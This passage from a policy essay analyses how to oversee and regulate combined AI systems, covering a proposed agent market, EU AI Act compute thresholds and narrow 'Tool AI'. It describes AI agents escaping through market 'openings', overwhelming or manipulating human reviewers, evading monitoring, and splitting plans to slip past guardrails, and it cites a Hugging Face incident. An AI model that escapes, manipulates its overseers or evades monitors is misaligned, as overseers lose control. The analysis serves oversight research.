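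Tomašev and colleagues weaken the claim further by conceding that every opening that makes the market useful is also a route by which an agent could cause harm or get out. They call this the leakage problem. The Hugging Face agents set up their message board through one such opening, a shared software store. A market with gateways to banks and customers would have many more.

Tomašev and colleagues also admit that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its actions. The Hugging Face agents posted 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Reading them at one minute each would have taken almost 1,200 hours, or 29 people working eight hours a day over the same period. Checking a sample takes less time but misses a lot. If reviewers look at a random 1% of actions, and 20 actions would reveal a harmful plan, they have only an 18% chance of seeing any of the 20.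 Weaker AI systems could help, though Tomašev and colleagues think more research is needed on whether they can safely oversee much stronger ones.

A merged or distilled model is easier to oversee in other respects. It has one developer, who can test exactly what customers will use, and nobody has to work out which company's agent caused a harm. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it in one step, although nobody can withdraw weights that the public has already downloaded. But fusing specialists into one model removes the messages between them, which an overseer could have checked for trouble.

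Researchers can look inside a model, but what they find is hard to interpret, partly because a single artificial neuron often plays a part in several unrelated concepts. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that these methods can't yet replace testing how a model behaves. A monitor can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

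A coordinator owned by one company seems easier to govern than an open network or a fused model. The company can log the messages its specialists exchange, it controls every part, and it can be sued. In an open network, each firm sees only its own share of the messages. Tomašev and colleagues' market would bring these shares together, but it needs a central body to run the directory and the log and control the off switch. They recognise that powerful people, or the network itself, might take control of that body.

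It is also unclear why anyone would join the market, since agents can already trade on the open internet without bonds, gateways or human checks. Governments or a few large platforms would probably have to make participation mandatory. The paper is a proposal with no experiments, and it acknowledges that many of its measures still need to be developed.

### How European law counts a combined system

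The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). This distinction matters for combined systems because a coordinator with ten specialists is one system but at least ten models.

Under the Act, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many different products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. The model's capabilities take priority over these criteria, so a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. Neither is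 a model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather.

The EU AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total.

For many language models, the number of operations is roughly

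6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens).

A model with 50 billion weights that trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore took 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the line. Ten such specialists took 3 × 10²⁵ between them, three times the threshold. Whether the law adds the ten figures together depends on how someone combines the models:

| How the ten specialists are combined | Operations that count | Above 10²⁵? |
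|---|---|---|
| Coordinator or network of agents | 3 × 10²⁴ for each model | No |
| Weight merging, with no shared training | 3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Weight merging, with a shared base model that took 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Distillation into a student that took 3 × 10²⁴ | Slightly more than 3 × 10²⁴ | No |

The guidelines include the training behind all the weights that go into a merged model. But the merge that crosses the line, of ten large models with no common origin, is one that engineers can't yet do well. Specialists that merge well usually share a base model. In the third row, each specialist added only 10²³ operations to the base, so the total is 2.9 × 10²⁴ + 10 × 10²³ = 3.9 × 10²⁴. (This assumes that the base counts once, which seems the natural reading.)

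When a model is distilled, the guidelines don't count the operations used to train its teachers. They count those used to generate training data that isn't public, and probably those the teachers use to rate the student's answers, but both are usually small compared with pre-training. A developer can therefore distil ten strong specialists into one student without getting much closer to the threshold.

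The threshold only creates a presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. This power could cover a distilled student model. It suits a coordinator less well, because the Commission designates models, and the combined ability may not belong to any one of them. If the coordinator is itself a powerful language model, the Commission could designate that. Otherwise, that leaves the Act's rules for AI systems.

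Companies often specialise a model that another company built. Under the guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether their changes took more than a third as many operations as the original training. Three companies could each add 30% of the original operations in turn, nearly doubling the total, without any of them passing that test. The test is even harder to apply to someone who merges other people's models, because merging takes almost no computation, but training the added models may have taken a great deal, and it is not clear which the test should count.

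The guidelines describe training compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". They don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission will enforce the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

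Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a developer never releases. The guidelines give the example of a model used in internal processes that are essential to a product or affect people's rights in the EU. This matters for combined systems because most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on an unreleased model.

European rules also address who is responsible inside a company. Under the code of practice for general-purpose models, each developer should assign four roles: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and checking independently that the work is good enough. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to do this. Assigning these roles would help after an accident with a merged model. But when agents from ten developers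 cause harm together, each developer may have filled all four roles while nobody was responsible for monitoring the group.

### Why training compute is a weak guide

Even for a single model, the number of training operations is a weaker guide to ability than the thresholds imply. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

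California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53 but since June has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵, a change McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

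Lowering the threshold would help, but perhaps not for long. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take 1.7 × 10²⁴ in a year and 2.8 × 10²³ in two. The European Commission can adjust its threshold to keep up, but a threshold low enough to cover every capable model would also cover many harmless ones.

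OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure. Developers would agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in this one. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which now supplies much of a model's ability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with abilities scored on Anthropic's own index:

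| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored higher. Such a limit would also miss most ways of combining systems, because developers usually train, merge and distil specialists after pre-training, and adding a coordinator does not change any model's loss.

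Kaplan would instead measure what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures suit combined systems better, because an auditor can test a coordinator and all its specialists together, as if they were a single model. But someone has to decide to test the whole system, and an auditor inside one company can't test a whole network spread over many companies.

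Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how well the company can oversee its agents' actions and intervene in them. This measure could also be useful for teams of agents, since it would show whether overseers were keeping up as the number of agents grew.

### Keeping AI narrow on purpose

Some researchers would rather not build systems that need so much oversight. Aguirre, for example, proposes Tool AI, in which no single system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

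Bengio and colleagues write that developers can make an agent less dangerous by restricting its knowledge to one field, restricting what it can do, or limiting how far ahead it plans. Each restriction can fail when someone adds another component. A second specialist system can supply the missing knowledge, and a program with more permissions can carry out the forbidden action. An agent that can plan only a day ahead might still work on a year-long project if a coordinator kept the overall plan and gave it new instructions every morning.

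The Scientist AI proposal would put broad knowledge in a system that has no goals and doesn't act. That system could train narrow agents for jobs that require action. It would have knowledge of medicine, engineering and law, while the knowledge of an agent that ran a factory would be limited to the factory.

The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before an agent takes an action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. For a combined system, the guardrail would have to assess actions together. If it allowed any single action with less than a 1% chance of harm, it would allow 100 actions with a 0.5% chance each, although the chance that at least one of them does harm is 39% if the risks are independent. A guardrail that assessed the whole plan could estimate their combined risk, but someone could still prevent this by splitting the plan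 among several systems.

The main objection to all these proposals is that people can recombine narrow tools. A regulator can approve each tool and still have no control over the short program that connects them. Controlling the coordinator might work better than controlling the specialists, because splitting up unfamiliar jobs takes broad understanding, which few narrow tools have. But anyone can already download a general model such as DeepSeek-V4 and use it to direct a set of specialists, so it may be too late to control any but the most capable coordinators.

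Competition is the other obstacle. A general model is already the cheaper choice for most jobs, so a company that sold only narrow tools would lose business to rivals that sold general ones, and Bengio and colleagues warn that competitive pressure makes developers less cautious. European law gives developers a small incentive to stay narrow, because narrow models are exempt from the duties on general-purpose ones, but the savings are probably small compared with what a general model can earn.

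Rules that keep AI narrow are therefore most likely to work where specialized systems already do the job better, as in weather forecasting, or where a regulator already approves each product, as with medical devices and aircraft. The regulator's approval could specify which tasks a system may perform and which other systems it may connect to.
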